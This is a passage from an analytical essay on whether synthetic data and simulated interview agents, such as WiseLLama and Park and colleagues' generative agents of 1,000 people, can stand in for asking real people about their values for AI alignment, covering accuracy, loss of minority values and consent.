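In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released WiseLLama-8B, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1. The developers began with collected and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. They then used a chain of prompts to have a language model reason about each user's situation, list what would be important to attend to, and write a reply based on that list. They trained WiseLLama on the results and also taught it to tag the parts of a reply that a value had inspired. In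 their example, a sentence recommending extreme sports has the tag "forbidden thrills" and the policy of attending to feelings of being fully alive.

The Meaning Alignment Institute published the WiseLLama model, the training data and the code, and says there is no accompanying paper. Its description of the model doesn't mention a moral graph or anyone who checked the policies, so it is unclear whether WiseLLama is the model meant in the project list. No headline in the institute's newsletter up to August 2025 announces results from a synthetic graph or an evaluation by crowd workers.

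Synthetic data is a sensible way to test whether training on attentional policies works at all, and it is much cheaper than interviewing thousands of people. But it lacks what the developers had said set their method apart. An auditor can trace a card from the trial back to something a participant typed, but can trace WiseLLama's policies only to a prompt. The definition of a value is also hard to apply to these policies, because it depends on what the person holding the value considers part of living well, and the policies didn't come from such a person.

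Generated values may also be blander than real ones. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (2025) found that language models' associations with moral words were more abstract and less varied than people's. Word association is very different from a values interview, but the finding is relevant because the card format was meant to avoid abstraction.

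### Simulating people who were interviewed

Other researchers have tried to simulate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers then created an "agent" of each person by giving a language model the whole transcript of that person's interview and telling it to imitate them. The agents and the people answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

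The agents matched 68.85% of people's survey answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The 85% accuracy the agents became known for is the first figure divided by the second. This adjustment is reasonable, since no model can be expected to predict answers that people change at random, but it hides how much of the score comes from questions that most people answer the same way.

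A later revision of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5) and 150 of the survey questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
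| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the earlier calculation, the interview agents would now score 87%, but guessing the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. The interviews closed half the gap between that crude guess and people's own consistency, which is still an achievement.

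Two further results support the idea that the conversation is only a source of data. When Park and colleagues reduced each transcript to a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell by less than one point, to 68.7%. In pilot tests, transcripts from the AI interviewer were as useful for prediction as those from trained human interviewers.

The failures matter more for values. Participants also played games for real money in which they decided how far to trust strangers or share with them. Interviews did not improve predictions of their choices, and no agent did better than guessing the average choice. The agents behaved too much like people who only want to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. In five social science experiments, the interview agents exaggerated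 the effects about fivefold in the median case. In an earlier experiment with hour-long AI interviews, predictions were even worse on dilemmas between values, where GPT-5 did no better than guessing the most common answer.

None of this work tested values cards. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls survey answers "a deliberately narrow facet" of what it would take to imitate someone. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that few evaluations check whether a simulated reply matches what the person said in an interview. That check is closer to what predicting a card would require.

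### Whether a prediction could replace asking

Park and colleagues built each agent from a two-hour interview, so an agent might replace the next interview with the same person, but not the first. Without any interview, a developer would have only demographic details, which improved on guessing the most common answer by about one percentage point. In another study, a month of chat messages predicted people's values moderately well, but this method also required people to have conversations.

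Even if models' predictions become right for nearly everyone, they could still miss values that few people hold. In the trial, only about six people held each value on average. If five of the 500 participants hold a value, a model that never predicts it is wrong about only 1% of participants, yet the value disappears from the graph. Models are likely to make this kind of mistake. According to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated survey answers can match people's averages but vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) attributes the lack of variety to training that makes models' answers too sanitised, and raises doubts about whether models can stand in for marginalised groups.

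Interviews reduce this problem but don't solve it. In the revised study, agents based on demographics showed 70% of the variation found among real people, and agents based on interviews and surveys showed 87%. The first version reported that interviews narrowed the gap in accuracy between racial groups, but in the revised version the gap was 1.8 percentage points wider for interview agents than for demographic agents. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals "does not guarantee fidelity for a population".

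A moral graph depends on unusual people more than a poll does. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging because it would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Their main example is "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had an abortion or considered one. It rose in the ranking as more people compared it with other values. A model given only someone's age, sex and party cannot determine whether they have had that experience or what they learned from it.

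Simulation has uses that don't require replacing anyone. A developer could try out interview questions on agents and fix the confusing ones before real people see them. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests having models predict parts of the graph they have not seen, to test how well they understand values. That test works only if people have filled in those parts.

Accuracy would not be enough when simulated people judge public decisions, as simulated adults judge Canada's national AI strategy in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). Even if a pollster could forecast an election perfectly, the country would still have to hold it, because a vote gives the winner authority as well as revealing what voters want. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly say their own process is legitimate only if participants believe that it collected input from the right group and counted it properly. When people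 are simulated instead of asked, the process has no input from them to count.

Park and colleagues took consent seriously. They worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months, told participants that models would simulate how they might behave, limited the agents to academic use, and let people withdraw their data for 25 years. But participants agreed only to be simulated for research, not to let an agent speak for them about how ChatGPT should advise a pregnant girl. Someone whose card a model predicts from demographics has not consented even to being simulated.

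A developer could instead predict a card and ask the person to approve it, much as researchers in the trial asked people to approve cards from strangers' interviews. This would restore consent and take perhaps a minute. But approval is weak evidence that a card is accurate, and the person would have no conversation in which to discover what the prediction had missed. They would also lose most of any clarity that comes from working out an answer. To measure that loss, researchers could give half the participants a predicted card and half an interview, then ask both groups a month later to explain the value in their own words.
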